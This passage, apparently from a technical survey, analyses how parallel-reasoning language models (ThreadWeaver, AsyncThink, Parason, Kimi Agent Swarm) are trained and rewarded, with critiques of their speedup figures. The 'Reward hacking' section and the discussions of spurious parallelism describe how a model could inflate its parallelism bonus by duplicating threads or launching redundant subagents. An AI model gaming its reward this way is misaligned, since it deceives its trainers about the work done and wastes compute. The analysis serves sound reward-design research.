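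where L_longest is the critical path and L_total is the number of tokens in all threads. A wrong answer gets 0. In the puzzle, the critical path is 1,500 of 2,400 tokens, so the bonus is 0.5 × (1 − 0.625) = 0.1875 and the reward is 1.1875. A correct single-threaded answer gets 1. The cap of 0.2 applies once the critical path is 60% of the total or less, and further parallelism earns nothing.

Wrong answers get no bonus, so a model can't gain by answering quickly but incorrectly. Experiments in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) support this design. They showed that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, a model may pursue the easy one even if its weight is small. Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better than adjusting the weights.

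However, a larger bonus doesn't always mean a shorter wait for the user, because the bonus depends on the ratio of the critical path to the total tokens, not on the path's length alone. If the model cut 500 tokens of dead ends from the puzzle's 600-token thread, the answer would take less computation and the wait would stay at 1,500 tokens, but the bonus would fall from 0.1875 to about 0.105. A single-threaded solution of 1,000 tokens would be faster than either version but would earn no bonus.

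Lian and colleagues considered penalizing the length of the critical path directly. They decided against it because token counts are hard to put on the same scale as correctness, and a badly scaled penalty could discourage the long reasoning that some problems need. The ratio, by contrast, always lies between 0 and 1.

### Why P-GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation

Lian and colleagues call their training algorithm parallelization-aware GRPO, or P-GRPO. Its main change from GRPO is that the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean reward, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. All threads still share one reward, so it is unclear where the model learns to plan.

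If two correct answers have rewards of 1.10 and 1.20, the mean is 1.15 and the standard deviation is 0.05. GRPO would give them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as it would give a wrong answer and a correct one. P-GRPO gives them −0.05 and +0.05. When one answer is wrong and the other is correct with a reward of 1.10, P-GRPO's advantages are −0.55 and +0.55, so correctness has 11 times the influence of this difference in speed.

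With GRPO, a smaller bonus would not have solved the problem. Halving both bonuses would also halve the standard deviation, so the advantages would still be −1 and +1.

The researchers trained the model both ways and tested it on AIME 2024:

| Advantage | Accuracy | Total tokens | Critical path | Total ÷ critical path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by the standard deviation | 74.8% | 30,100 | 18,700 | 1.61 |
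| Mean subtracted only | 79.9% | 21,100 | 16,900 | 1.25 |

The version with division did better on the ratio used in the reward. An answer with its average lengths would get a bonus of 0.19, close to the maximum. But this version was less accurate, had a longer critical path, and wrote 43% more tokens. Its gain was spurious parallelism, because it raised the ratio by adding text to the threads rather than by shortening the critical path. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the limit of 40,000 tokens per answer, which longer answers reach more often. The comparison covers only 30 problems, but with 32 answers to each, sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the five-point gap in accuracy.

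Dropping the division does not fix every combination of rewards. Liu and colleagues tried it when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use tools, with one reward for correct tool calls and another for the output format. The model learned to make correct calls about as well as with ordinary GRPO, but it did not learn the format. Their own method normalizes each reward separately before adding them. In ThreadWeaver, this would bring back the advantages of −1 and +1 whenever all answers are correct, unless the bonus received a small weight after normalization. Liu and colleagues apply their weights at that point, so the two approaches could be combined.

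### Speed and accuracy against a sequential model

For comparison, Lian and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary GRPO on the same problems for the same number of steps. This is a better control than Parallel-R1 or NPR had, because both models start from the same strong reasoner and the sequential one has no forked format to unlearn. However, the sequential model did not have the round of self-training that ThreadWeaver had.

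Average accuracy over six mathematics tests was 71.9% for ThreadWeaver and 72.2% for the sequential model. The largest differences were a gain of 1.6 points on AIME 2024 and a loss of 1.5 on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. The token counts varied more:

| Test | Sequential model, tokens | ThreadWeaver, total | ThreadWeaver, critical path | Speedup within the trace | Speedup over sequential |
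|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19,400 | 21,100 | 16,900 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| AIME 2025 | 24,600 | 27,300 | 24,000 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| AMC 2023 | 13,800 | 15,000 | 12,000 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| MATH500 | 7,200 | 7,700 | 6,400 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Minerva Math | 10,600 | 8,400 | 7,300 | 1.14 | 1.53 |
| OlympiadBench | 15,200 | 15,500 | 12,800 | 1.22 | 1.21 |

The speedups are averages over individual problems, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the average lengths.

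The speedup within the trace, or self-parallelism speedup, shows only how much ThreadWeaver's own threads overlap. The speedup over sequential divides the sequential model's tokens by ThreadWeaver's critical path, which is closer to what a user would notice. In terms of lengths, the two are related by

speedup over sequential = (sequential tokens / ThreadWeaver total) × (ThreadWeaver total / critical path)

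The within-trace figure leaves out the first factor. Forking adds text that a sequential model would not write, such as the outlines and any work that threads repeat because they can't read one another. On AIME 2025, the first factor is 0.90 and the second is 1.14, so most of the gain from overlapping threads disappears. Lian and colleagues found that the model's answers contained more self-checking on this test, which they attribute to limited training data.

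On Minerva Math, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, ThreadWeaver wrote fewer tokens than the sequential model, which alone would have made it about 1.26 times as fast. Running threads in parallel contributed a factor of only 1.15. Lian and colleagues attribute the reported speedup of 1.53 to the many independent calculations and checks in these problems, but more of it comes from shorter output. The self-training traces had to meet a length limit, which may have taught the model to write less. A sequential model trained on equally short traces might save as much, so the speedup is weak evidence for forking.

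ThreadWeaver's average speedup over the sequential model is 1.22 if every problem within a test counts equally. Dividing the sequential model's average length of 15,100 tokens by ThreadWeaver's 13,200 gives 1.14. The second figure is probably the better summary because it gives more weight to long answers, which ThreadWeaver is meant to shorten. Results on individual problems range from a slight slowdown to a speedup of 3.56.

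Lian and colleagues also measured clock time on 50 MATH500 problems. The average answer took 162 seconds on one GPU with the client bypassed, and 142 seconds on four GPUs with threads running in parallel. This speedup is also 1.14, but it compares ThreadWeaver with itself rather than with the sequential model. It is best compared with the within-trace speedup of 1.22 on the same test, and the difference suggests how much scheduling and other overhead slow ThreadWeaver down. The four-GPU run reserved 3.5 times as much GPU time. The model has no information about how many GPUs are available, and a typical fork in its self-generated traces has only two or three threads, so four GPUs may have been more than it could use.

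On AIME 2024, ThreadWeaver's parallel ratio was 85.2%. (The project page by Lian and colleagues lists 79.9%, which is also the accuracy, so it is probably a copying error.) Parallel-R1's alternating reward had kept the ratio at 63.0%. ThreadWeaver's bonus may have prevented serial collapse, but the researchers do not report a run without it. The within-trace speedup was 1.22 in the self-generated traces, before reinforcement learning, and 1.25 on AIME 2024 afterward. The problems differ, but the similar figures suggest the bonus mostly preserved the forking the model had already learned.

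Running the threads in parallel during reinforcement learning brought small improvements in accuracy and critical path length. The model reached 79.9% on AIME 2024 with a critical path of 16,900 tokens, compared with 78.4% and 17,300 tokens when it wrote the threads one after another in training.

### A derivation and a numerical check

One MATH500 problem is to find the value of sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) · sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4). The model writes A for arcsin 0.4 and B for arcsin 0.5, which makes the expression sin(A + B) · sin(B − A), and then forks twice.

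In the first fork, one thread is assigned to expand both sines, but because the expansion is cumbersome, it switches to an identity that turns the product into (cos 2A − cos 2B) / 2. The other thread works with decimals and gets about 0.09. In the second fork, one thread continues the derivation, calculating cos 2A = 0.68 and cos 2B = 0.5, which gives exactly 0.09. The other confirms this with another numerical estimate.

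The numerical check is useful because it does not depend on the identity. The parent reversed the identity's sign in its outline for the second fork, which would have led to −0.09. The deriving thread used the correct version, which was already in the text from the first fork. If it had followed the outline, the numerical result would have exposed the mistake. This is a better check than those in the printed Parallel-R1 examples, where the threads recalculated nothing or copied an error. The second numerical thread adds little, though, because the first fork had already produced an estimate.

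Such patterns, including checking one step while working on the next, more likely come from the cold start, although Xie and Lian describe them as emerging from training. In their instructions for marking the traces, Lian and colleagues told GPT-5 that checking an intermediate step can often run alongside the steps that follow.

A second example shows a poor division of work. The model had to find how many zeros 42! ends with, which is the number of times 5 divides it (8 + 1 = 9). It outlined this calculation for one thread and a test of the method on 10! and 25! for the other. According to Lian and colleagues, both threads did both jobs. The answer was correct, but the fork saved little or no time, and the reward would still have included a bonus for forking.

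### Reward hacking and broken formats

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the designers wanted. A model could do this here by duplicating its work. Suppose a correct single-threaded answer has 1,000 tokens. If the model instead writes 800 of those tokens in each of two identical threads, the total is 1,800 tokens and the critical path is still 1,000. The answer earns the full bonus of 0.2, although it uses 80% more tokens and is no faster.

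Lian and colleagues discuss this risk in an appendix and report no clear evidence of it in their experiments. They credit three safeguards: the model learned meaningful ways to divide a problem during the cold start, an answer can't exceed 40,000 tokens across all threads, and the bonus is small and capped. They add that future systems may need a penalty on the length of the critical path.

The test of dividing by the standard deviation suggests that the most important safeguard is keeping the bonus small relative to correctness. The versions with and without this division had the same cold start and, as far as the paper indicates, the same token limit and reward formula. When the division made the bonus count as much as correctness, the model wrote far more text in parallel and had a longer critical path, despite the cold start and the token limit. The finding of no clear evidence applies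 to the final version, and even there the paper doesn't measure how often threads repeat each other's work, though the 42! example shows that they do at least sometimes.

Reinforcement learning also made malformed answers more common. On AIME 2024, the share of well-formed answers fell from 77.0% to 72.4%. Without the self-training round, it fell from 56.4% to 41.9%. Malformed answers often ran out of tokens or ended without closing a parallel block. Lian and colleagues expected some decline, because the reward depends only on the final answer and the token counts, so a correct answer isn't penalized for a broken block. NPR excludes malformed answers from its updates. A milder change for ThreadWeaver would be to give the bonus only to correct answers that are also well formed.

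## AsyncThink and Parason: more kinds of fork and join

In ThreadWeaver, the parent stops when it forks and continues only after every thread has finished. AsyncThink and Parason give the model more choices. AsyncThink, which Microsoft Research released in October 2025, lets the parent keep working after a fork and collect the results one at a time. In Parason, released in August 2026, the parent labels each thread as either a subtask, whose result it needs, or a trial, one of several attempts.

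### Joining one thread while others run

Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Agentic Organization*, use a single language model in two roles. The parent thread is the organizer and the child threads are workers. A pool of c agents consists of one organizer and up to c − 1 workers. The organizer has four actions:

- **Think:** It continues its own reasoning.
- **Fork:** It writes a numbered tag around a short task. A worker starts on the task at once, and the organizer carries on writing.
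- **Join:** It writes a tag with the number of an earlier fork. If that worker has finished, the result goes straight into the organizer's text. If not, the organizer pauses until that worker is done, while the others keep running.
- **Answer:** It gives the final answer, which ends the run.

A worker receives general instructions and its task, but not the organizer's reasoning. The worker is prompted for a short summary, so the join returns a thread summary rather than the worker's full text.

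A parent that can keep writing after a fork may still have to join all its threads at once. In *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026), the main thread can write while its forks run, but a synchronization marker pauses it until all of them have finished. In one example, the forks end at steps 22 and 34, and the main thread resumes at step 34. In *Divide-and-Conquer CoT* (Mahankali, Wen and Ma, 2026), the parent starts three workers at a time and waits for all three.

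Suppose an organizer writes 100 tokens, starts worker 1, writes 50 more and starts worker 2. Worker 1 needs 300 tokens and worker 2 needs 900. The organizer has 200 tokens of its own work to do, then 400 that build on worker 1's result, and finally 150 that need worker 2's. The total is 2,100 tokens, but the critical path depends on how the organizer waits:

| How the organizer waits | Critical path |
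|---|---|
| Stops at the fork until both workers finish | 1,800 |
| Does its own work, then waits for both | 1,600 |
| Joins each worker when it needs the result | 1,200 |

In the last row, the organizer reaches the first join after 350 tokens and waits until worker 1 finishes at 400. It then works until 800 and waits for worker 2, which finishes at 1,050. At each join, the rule is

time of join = max(organizer's arrival, worker's start + worker's length)

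A parent with a better plan could reach 1,200 with an ordinary fork by having worker 1's thread continue with the 400 follow-up tokens and putting its own 200 tokens in a third thread. Joining threads separately is therefore most useful when the parent can't tell in advance what it will do with a result.

The organizer also has to name which worker to join. If that worker is slow, the organizer waits even if another has already finished. It has no command to cancel a worker that is no longer needed.

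### Training the organizer

For the cold start, Chi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write example traces for both roles. In most of them, GPT-4o either started one worker and joined it before starting the next, or started all the workers and then joined them all. To get more variety, the researchers generated random sequences of forks and joins and told GPT-4o to follow them. The model trained on these traces learned the format but almost never solved a problem.

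Reinforcement learning then used a variant of GRPO in which the organizer and its workers share one advantage. An answer with a format error, such as joining a worker that doesn't exist, gets a fixed penalty. Any other answer gets

R = accuracy + λ × min(u, τ) / τ

where u is the share of the pool in use, averaged over the critical path, λ sets the size of the bonus, and τ is a cap. The definition of u mentions only active workers, but the reported values make sense only if the organizer counts too. In that case, u is the total tokens divided by the critical path, then divided by c. For the example above, it is 2,100 / 1,200 / 3, or 58%.

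This is the ratio that ThreadWeaver rewards, divided by c, and it has the same weakness, since a model can raise it by adding text to its threads. Unlike ThreadWeaver, AsyncThink also gives the bonus to wrong answers. The cap is meant to limit this, because keeping workers busy is usually easier than finding the right answer.

### Accuracy and waiting time

Chi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two kinds of problem. The first was a harder form of Countdown, in which the model must find four different solutions to each puzzle. With one worker, AsyncThink found all four in 89.0% of puzzles, compared with 68.6% for a single-threaded model and 70.5% for a vote over two of that model's answers. The organizer could write about 2,000 tokens before each join, and the limit then reset, so joining also gave it more room to write. The critical path averaged 4,525 tokens.

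The second kind of task was competition mathematics, with three workers. Each worker could write up to 512 tokens, as could the organizer before each join. The voting baseline took the majority answer from four separate attempts.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Critical path | AMC 2023 | Critical path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single thread, trained with a 1,000-token limit | 24.7% | 1,023 | 59.5% | 990 |
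| Single thread, trained with a 2,000-token limit | 35.3% | 2,048 | 67.0% | 2,001 |
| Vote over four, trained with a 2,000-token limit | 38.7% | 2,048 | 72.8% | 2,031 |
| AsyncThink | 38.7% | 1,468 | 73.3% | 1,460 |

AsyncThink matched the vote on AIME with a 28% shorter critical path. The saving in computation seems larger. On AMC, AsyncThink used 44.8% of the four-agent pool, which works out to roughly 2,600 tokens per answer, compared with about 8,000 for four separate attempts.

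But the token budgets are very small. The 2,000-token baselines hit their limit on nearly every AIME problem, so the comparison mostly shows how well each method works with too few tokens. Mahankali and colleagues point out that AsyncThink started from a non-thinking model. They started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small model that already reasons at length, and cut its longest path by 35–40% with similar accuracy, even though their parent always waits for every worker. The two systems differ in many other ways, so it isn't clear how much AsyncThink gained from joining workers separately.

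### How AsyncThink's forks changed in training

During training on Countdown, the critical path first grew to its limit of about 8,000 tokens. It then shrank as the model forked more often and kept both agents busy for more of the time. Removing parts of the training shows what produced this:

| Model | Countdown accuracy | Pool in use | AMC accuracy | Pool in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 0.0% | 49.2% | 3.6% | 33.3% |
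| Reinforcement learning, no cold start | 64.8% | 50.0% | 54.9% | 25.0% |
| Both, no concurrency bonus | 85.3% | 61.3% | 71.3% | 26.1% |
| Full training | 89.0% | 64.7% | 73.3% | 44.8% |

A figure of 50% on Countdown, with two agents, or 25% on AMC, with four, means that only one agent works at a time. The model without a cold start did fork, but its organizer and workers never ran at the same time.

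The concurrency bonus had very different effects on the two tasks. On Countdown, the model used more of the pool after reinforcement learning even without the bonus. On mathematics without the bonus, the share of the pool in use fell from 33.3% to 26.1%, which is almost serial. This agrees with results from the earlier systems, where an outcome reward increased forking on Pan and colleagues' Countdown puzzles but led to serial collapse in Parallel-R1.

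The parallel ratio would not detect this kind of serial collapse. If an organizer starts one worker, waits for it, and then starts another, the ratio counts this as forking even though it saves no time. Chi and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added a reward for forking again after a join. Training became unstable and sometimes settled into alternating forks and joins with hardly any overlap.

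The model also forked on tasks it had not trained on. After training only on Countdown, it solved 89.4% of 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, with a critical path of 2,853 tokens. The single-threaded model, also trained on Countdown, solved 65.7% with 2,056 tokens, and voting raised that to 84.2% with 3,695. Voting therefore achieved most of the gain over a single thread, but AsyncThink added about five points with a shorter critical path. Both tasks are small search puzzles, so this is modest evidence of transfer. The paper also includes forked answers to a graph problem and a genetics problem, but two chosen examples can't show how often such forks help.

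### Subtasks and trials

Parason records how a worker's result relates to the others, which AsyncThink's fork tags don't. Zhang and colleagues use "subtask" for a step on a known path to the solution and "trial" for an idea that may or may not work. They had a language model apply these definitions to existing reasoning traces. In DeepSeek-V4's answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, it classed 65.5% of the steps as trials.

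A small problem illustrates the difference. A rectangle is 10 units wide and 8 tall, and someone cuts a piece 4 wide and 3 tall from one corner. What area remains?

The parent splits the L-shape into two rectangles and gives each to a thread as a subtask. One thread finds 6 × 8 = 48, and the other finds 4 × 5 = 20. The parent adds these to get 68.

When the threads are two trials, each tries to solve the whole problem, so either thread's answer is enough. One splits the shape and gets 48 + 20 = 68, and the other subtracts the missing corner and gets 80 − 12 = 68.

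| | Two subtasks | Two trials |
|---|---|---|
| When the parent can continue | After both threads finish | After one thread succeeds |
| If a thread fails | The parent has to redo that part | The parent can use the other answer |
| What the join should keep | Both areas, and which part each one measures | One answer with its method, and whether the other thread agreed, disagreed or failed |

The parent would give a wrong answer if the join confused subtasks with trials. Keeping only the first result from the subtasks would give 48 or 20, and adding the results of the trials would give 136.

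For trials, a join could also save time by stopping the remaining threads after the first success. *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) does this for 3-SAT, a puzzle that involves setting yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions. Its 600-million-parameter model, trained only by imitation, picks a variable and starts one thread for each value. If one thread reports a solution, the parent stops the other thread and any threads it has started. On puzzles with 8 to 20 variables, this was faster than waiting for both, especially when one branch needed far more work than the other.

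Stopping early is safe in 3-SAT because a solution is easy to check. In the area problem, a thread that wrongly reports 73 might finish first, and stopping the other thread would hide the only sign of the mistake. A join for trials therefore has to trade speed against the chance to compare answers.

Some forks don't fit either label. If a 3-SAT puzzle has no solution, the parent needs both results, because it can rule out a solution only after both threads have failed. AsyncThink's graph problem is another case. The task was to find the smallest set of points that touches every line in a small network, with one point already chosen. A worker examined sets that included point 4 and found one with two points, while the organizer examined sets without point 4, and its best had four points. Each set was valid, as with trials, but the organizer needed both to pick the smaller one.

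### Parason's grammar and its join

Parason's format is a context-free grammar, a set of rules for which tags may follow or contain which others. As in ThreadWeaver, the parent opens a parallel block and writes an outline for each thread, but in Parason it also labels each thread a Subtask or a Trial. The tool XGrammar enforces these rules by ruling out invalid tokens as the model writes.

The runtime treats each branch as a tool call, the mechanism a model normally uses to request a web search or run a program. It calls one worker for each entry in the outline and inserts the replies into the parent's text. Zhang and colleagues added this to SGLang without changing the model's architecture.

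Parason's join does not use the labels. Whether the threads are subtasks or trials, the parent waits for the slowest one, and the runtime returns the text of all of them. The label can still affect the answer, because the parent reads it and can learn to combine subtasks and choose between trials. But Parason doesn't use the opportunity trials offer to save time by not waiting for all of them, or to save context space by discarding some.

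Context-free grammars can also allow blocks inside other blocks. But Parason's training traces come from ThreadWeaver, which uses only one level of forking, and Zhang and colleagues give no separate results for nested forks.

### Training with two labels

The supervised data are 964 traces from ThreadWeaver, in which Gemini 3 Flash labeled every parallel block. For blocks labeled as trials, Qwen3-8B wrote more attempts, and Gemini 3 Flash supplied their goals.

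Reinforcement learning used the same problems as ThreadWeaver. A wrong answer gets −1, and a correct one gets

R = 1 + 2 × (−α × t + β₁ × s + β₂ × v + b)

Here t, s and v measure how many standard deviations the answer is above or below average: t for the length of its critical path, s for its share of tokens in subtasks, and v for its share in trials. The designers set α, β₁ and β₂, and b is a capped bonus like ThreadWeaver's. With β₂ = 0.1, a correct answer whose trial share is one standard deviation above average gains 0.2. With α = 0.1, a correct answer whose critical path is one standard deviation longer than average loses 0.2.

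The reward measures savings in standard deviations, so it doesn't reflect their absolute size. If the standard deviation of critical paths is about 100 tokens, saving 100 tokens earns the same reward as saving 5,000 when the standard deviation is about 5,000. The rewards for subtasks and trials also depend only on where the tokens are, so redundant threads can raise them as easily as useful ones.

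Such terms can also dominate training once most answers are correct. Mahankali and colleagues, whose reward also combines correctness with path length, found that accuracy stopped improving while the model kept shortening its answers. They suspected that the cause was problems on which every answer was correct, and removed them partway through training.

### Parason against ThreadWeaver and a sequential model

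Zhang and colleagues say they compare Parason with sequential models trained from the same starting point, but their main results include no such models. The closest substitute is the sequential Qwen3-8B that Lian and colleagues trained on the same problem set. The table combines figures from both papers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 | Average | Critical path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
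| Sequential model | 78.3% | 61.6% | 92.6% | 91.8% | 81.1% | 16,300 |
| ThreadWeaver | 79.9% | 60.5% | 92.3% | 91.4% | 81.0% | 14,800 |
| Parason, supervised only | 73.5% | 67.9% | 93.9% | 93.4% | 82.2% | 13,200 |
| Parason, most accurate version | 78.2% | 68.9% | 97.5% | 94.2% | 84.7% | 14,500 |
| Parason, fastest version | 76.9% | 66.6% | 97.2% | 94.6% | 83.8% | 12,100 |

(The Parason paper has ThreadWeaver's AMC and MATH500 scores the wrong way round, which doesn't affect the average.)

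Parason's most accurate version beats ThreadWeaver by 3.7 points on average, mainly because of AIME 2025 and AMC. But on AIME 2025, Parason was already 7.4 points ahead before any reinforcement learning. It had learned from nearly the same traces as ThreadWeaver, so the labels are unlikely to account for such a large gap. Different test settings, such as the limit on answer length, could explain much of it. All 12 versions trained with reinforcement learning keep the labels, so the labels' contribution remains unknown.

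Parason's headline acceleration of about 1.7 is its total tokens divided by the length of its critical path, so it doesn't measure the speedup over the sequential model. In the table, the sequential model's answers are 1.1 times as long as the critical path of Parason's most accurate version and 1.3 times as long as that of its fastest version.

A breakdown of AIME 2024 by difficulty suggests even less of a gain on that test. Over its 30 problems, one trained version of Parason wrote an average of about 32,800 tokens, with a critical path of 19,000, while the sequential model wrote 19,400. A user would have waited about as long for either model, though Parason wrote 1.7 times as many tokens. In measured clock time, Parason was 1.4 to 1.6 times faster with its threads running in parallel than one after another, but that comparison again leaves out the sequential model.

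Reinforcement learning helped most when the critical path had a strict limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, a version trained with a subtask reward solved 34.7% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 16.8% after supervised training alone. With 8,192 tokens, the scores were 60.3% and 41.8%. The model had learned to reach more answers within the limit, either by moving work into threads or by writing less before it answered.

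Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewarding trials improves accuracy and rewarding subtasks shortens the wait. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. They trained six pairs of versions that differ only in which kind of thread earned the reward, and the version rewarded for trials was more accurate in every pair, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. But the wait, measured by the critical path, was about the same with either reward. It averaged about 14,500 tokens without a length penalty and about 12,600 with one.

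## Kimi Agent Swarm: trained forking in a product

AsyncThink and Parason divide up reasoning on puzzles and mathematics. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2.5 to divide up work that needs tools, such as searching the web or reading a hundred documents. It released the model with this feature, called Agent Swarm, on January 27, 2026, and explained the training in a technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026). The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token, while most of the earlier experiments used models with four or eight billion parameters.

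### An orchestrator with two extra tools

The parent in a swarm is the orchestrator, and its children are subagents. Both can search the web and open pages. The orchestrator has two more tools:

- **create_subagent** defines a type of subagent by giving it a name and a system prompt (standing instructions about its role and limits).
- **assign_task** starts a subagent of that type on a task. Several of these calls at once amount to a fork.

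Each subagent works in its own context and sends back a single message when done, so the join returns a thread summary. The orchestrator waits for the whole group before continuing, as the parent does in ThreadWeaver.

The orchestrator defines its subagents' roles during the task, not in advance. A diagram in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* launch post shows it creating an AI Researcher, a Physics Researcher and a Fact Checker. These roles affect only a subagent's instructions, not its weights, so the Physics Researcher has no more knowledge of physics than the Fact Checker.

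In the report's longest example, a user wants a web page about 24 hours of video game footage, stored in 32 files. The orchestrator lists the files and starts 32 subagents, one per video. Each subagent extracts frames, saves a timeline to a file and returns a short message. The orchestrator reads all 32 timelines, starts nine more subagents to cut clips, and builds the page. Saving to files lets the subagents pass on more detail than fits in a message and lets the orchestrator choose what to open.

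The example shows that the orchestrator can manage a large fork, but it is poor evidence that training taught the model when to fork. The orchestrator's printed reasoning cites a file with instructions to use parallel subagents for any video of 25 megabytes or more.

### Why Moonshot froze the subagents

Moonshot calls its training method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). It trains only the orchestrator. The subagents run on frozen checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved earlier in training. The orchestrator reads the subagents' messages, but the training update excludes the tokens they wrote, just as it would exclude the text of a web search result. AsyncThink instead trains the organizer and its workers together, using one shared advantage.

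The Kimi Team give two reasons for freezing the subagents. One is the difficulty of credit assignment. A reward shared by every agent reinforces careless work in a successful run and discourages good work in a failed one.

The other reason to keep the subagents fixed is stability. If their abilities shifted with every update, the orchestrator would have to learn to delegate to subagents that kept changing. A way of dividing the task that worked at one point in training might fail later only because the subagents were different.

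Freezing the subagents prevents training from reinforcing the wrong subagent behavior, but the orchestrator still has to learn from noisy results. Its reward depends on the subagents' work, so a good plan gets a low reward whenever a subagent fails. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a help page for the product, therefore overstates the benefit when it claims that freezing makes all credit and responsibility clearly belong to the orchestrator's scheduling decisions.

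Freezing also makes the swarm better described as a model that learns to delegate to other versions of itself than as one model forking itself. In Pan and colleagues' system, parent and children share weights, and training adjusts both. In PARL, each update moves the orchestrator further from the checkpoint its subagents use. To save computation, the Kimi Team also began with small subagents and switched to larger models later, so the orchestrator was managing a different model for part of the training. In the tests, the subagents were based on K2.5, but the Kimi Team does not specify whether they ran its final weights.

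### A reward that changes during training

The reward for a run has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures the success and quality of the final result. The other two each target a particular failure:

- **r_parallel** rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. It targets serial collapse, which the Kimi Team define as a local optimum where the orchestrator falls back on working as a single agent. Early in training, an orchestrator may delegate so badly that it does better alone. Outcome rewards would then strengthen the habit of working alone before the orchestrator had learned to delegate well.
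- **r_finish** rewards the share of subtasks that subagents complete. It targets spurious parallelism, which in Moonshot's definition means starting many subagents to raise the parallelism measure without dividing the task meaningfully.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result. This avoids the lasting conflict between forking and accuracy that a permanent bonus can cause, as it did in Parallel-R1. The training algorithm, like ThreadWeaver's, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it doesn't magnify the bonuses.

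Completing a subtask is weak evidence that it was useful. If an orchestrator sends ten subagents to look up the same date, all ten can finish, giving a perfect completion rate. Completion also doesn't guarantee that a subagent's message is accurate. The term does discourage subtasks that are too large or vague to complete, and subagents that the orchestrator creates but never uses properly. The report doesn't explain how the training software decides that a subtask is complete.

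The reward for creating subagents has a similar gap. On its help page, Moonshot describes serial collapse as handing everything to one subagent, which differs slightly from the report's definition. An orchestrator that does this may still earn some of the bonus for creating a subagent, even though nothing runs in parallel. It may also earn some by starting several subagents one after another, a pattern Chi and colleagues sometimes saw in AsyncThink.

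The Kimi Team reports that accuracy and parallelism both rose gradually during training. This is encouraging because the bonuses were shrinking over the same period. But the report doesn't give their starting weights or the schedule for reducing them, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came after the bonuses had faded. It also includes no training run without r_parallel or r_finish, and none in which the subagents learn.

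### Critical steps

PARL measures waiting time in critical steps, a version of the critical path that counts tool calls and other actions instead of tokens. It divides a run into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or launches a group of subagents. The total is

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

where S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by subagent i. Only the longest subagent in each group counts.

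Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents, the subagents take 10, 6 and 4 steps, and the orchestrator takes one more step to finish. The run takes 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 critical steps. If the orchestrator instead splits the 10-step task into two five-step tasks, the longest subagent takes 6 steps and the total falls to 8.

| Plan | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does all 20 steps of research, then finishes | 21 | 21 |
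| Subagents of 10, 6 and 4 steps | 12 | 22 |
| Subagents of 6, 5, 5 and 4 steps | 8 | 22 |
| The same four, plus ten that repeat the six-step task | 8 | 82 |

The Kimi Team note that extra subagents bring little benefit under this measure unless they shorten the longest branch. But as the last row shows, an orchestrator can launch any number of redundant subagents in a group without increasing the number of critical steps, as long as none takes longer than the slowest useful one. Counting critical steps therefore encourages a balanced division of work but doesn't discourage launching redundant subagents.

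A step is also only a rough unit of time, because a one-second search counts the same as a page that takes thirty seconds to load.

Training limits the critical steps in a run rather than the total steps. With a limit of 50, a single agent could not read 200 web pages one at a time, but ten subagents could read 20 each, for a total of 22 critical steps. In the launch post, Moonshot AI describes this limit as a bottleneck that makes sequential execution impractical.

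The Kimi Team write in their report that they do not presume parallelism to be an advantage and that the orchestrator learns whether, when and how to use it. But if a single agent can't finish a task within the limit, the orchestrator can earn the outcome reward only by forking. It can still learn how to divide such a task and how many subagents to use. To learn when to work alone, it would need tasks where delegation gains nothing or makes the result worse.

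### Prompts that favor parallel work

The training tasks also favor parallel work. The Kimi Team wrote synthetic prompts that are hard to complete in sequence within the limits on steps and tool calls. Some require wide search, which means checking many independent sources. Others require deep search, with several lines of reasoning that come together only at the end. The team also added tasks modeled on real work, such as analyzing long documents and downloading many files.

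None of these prompts includes an instruction to work in parallel. The help page gives a simple example, a request for the weather in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, which doesn't mention subagents but consists of three independent lookups. An orchestrator that tries dividing the work will tend to finish more often, and training reinforces that choice. ThreadWeaver's cold start, by comparison, used example traces in which another model had already marked where to fork.

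In the tests, however, the model received some encouragement to fork. The description of the assign_task tool advises launching several agents at once whenever possible to maximize performance, and the system prompt asks for the highest efficiency. The forking could therefore come partly from training and partly from these instructions.

Testing the model from before PARL with the same tools and instructions would help show how much the training itself contributed. The report compares the swarm with a single agent but not with an untrained orchestrator. Accuracy rose during training, which suggests that the orchestrator improved on the training tasks, but how much PARL contributed to the scores on public tests remains unknown.

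### Scores and speed

The Kimi Team tested the swarm on three sets of tasks. BrowseComp's questions take many steps of web research to answer. WideSearch requires gathering many pieces of information from different sources, and its score combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of required items the agent found. Swarm Bench, Moonshot's own set, covers open web research, bulk downloads, reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of more than 100,000 words.

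| Test | K2.5, one agent | K2.5, one agent with context management | K2.5 swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | – | 79.0% |
| Swarm Bench | 41.6% | – | 58.3% |

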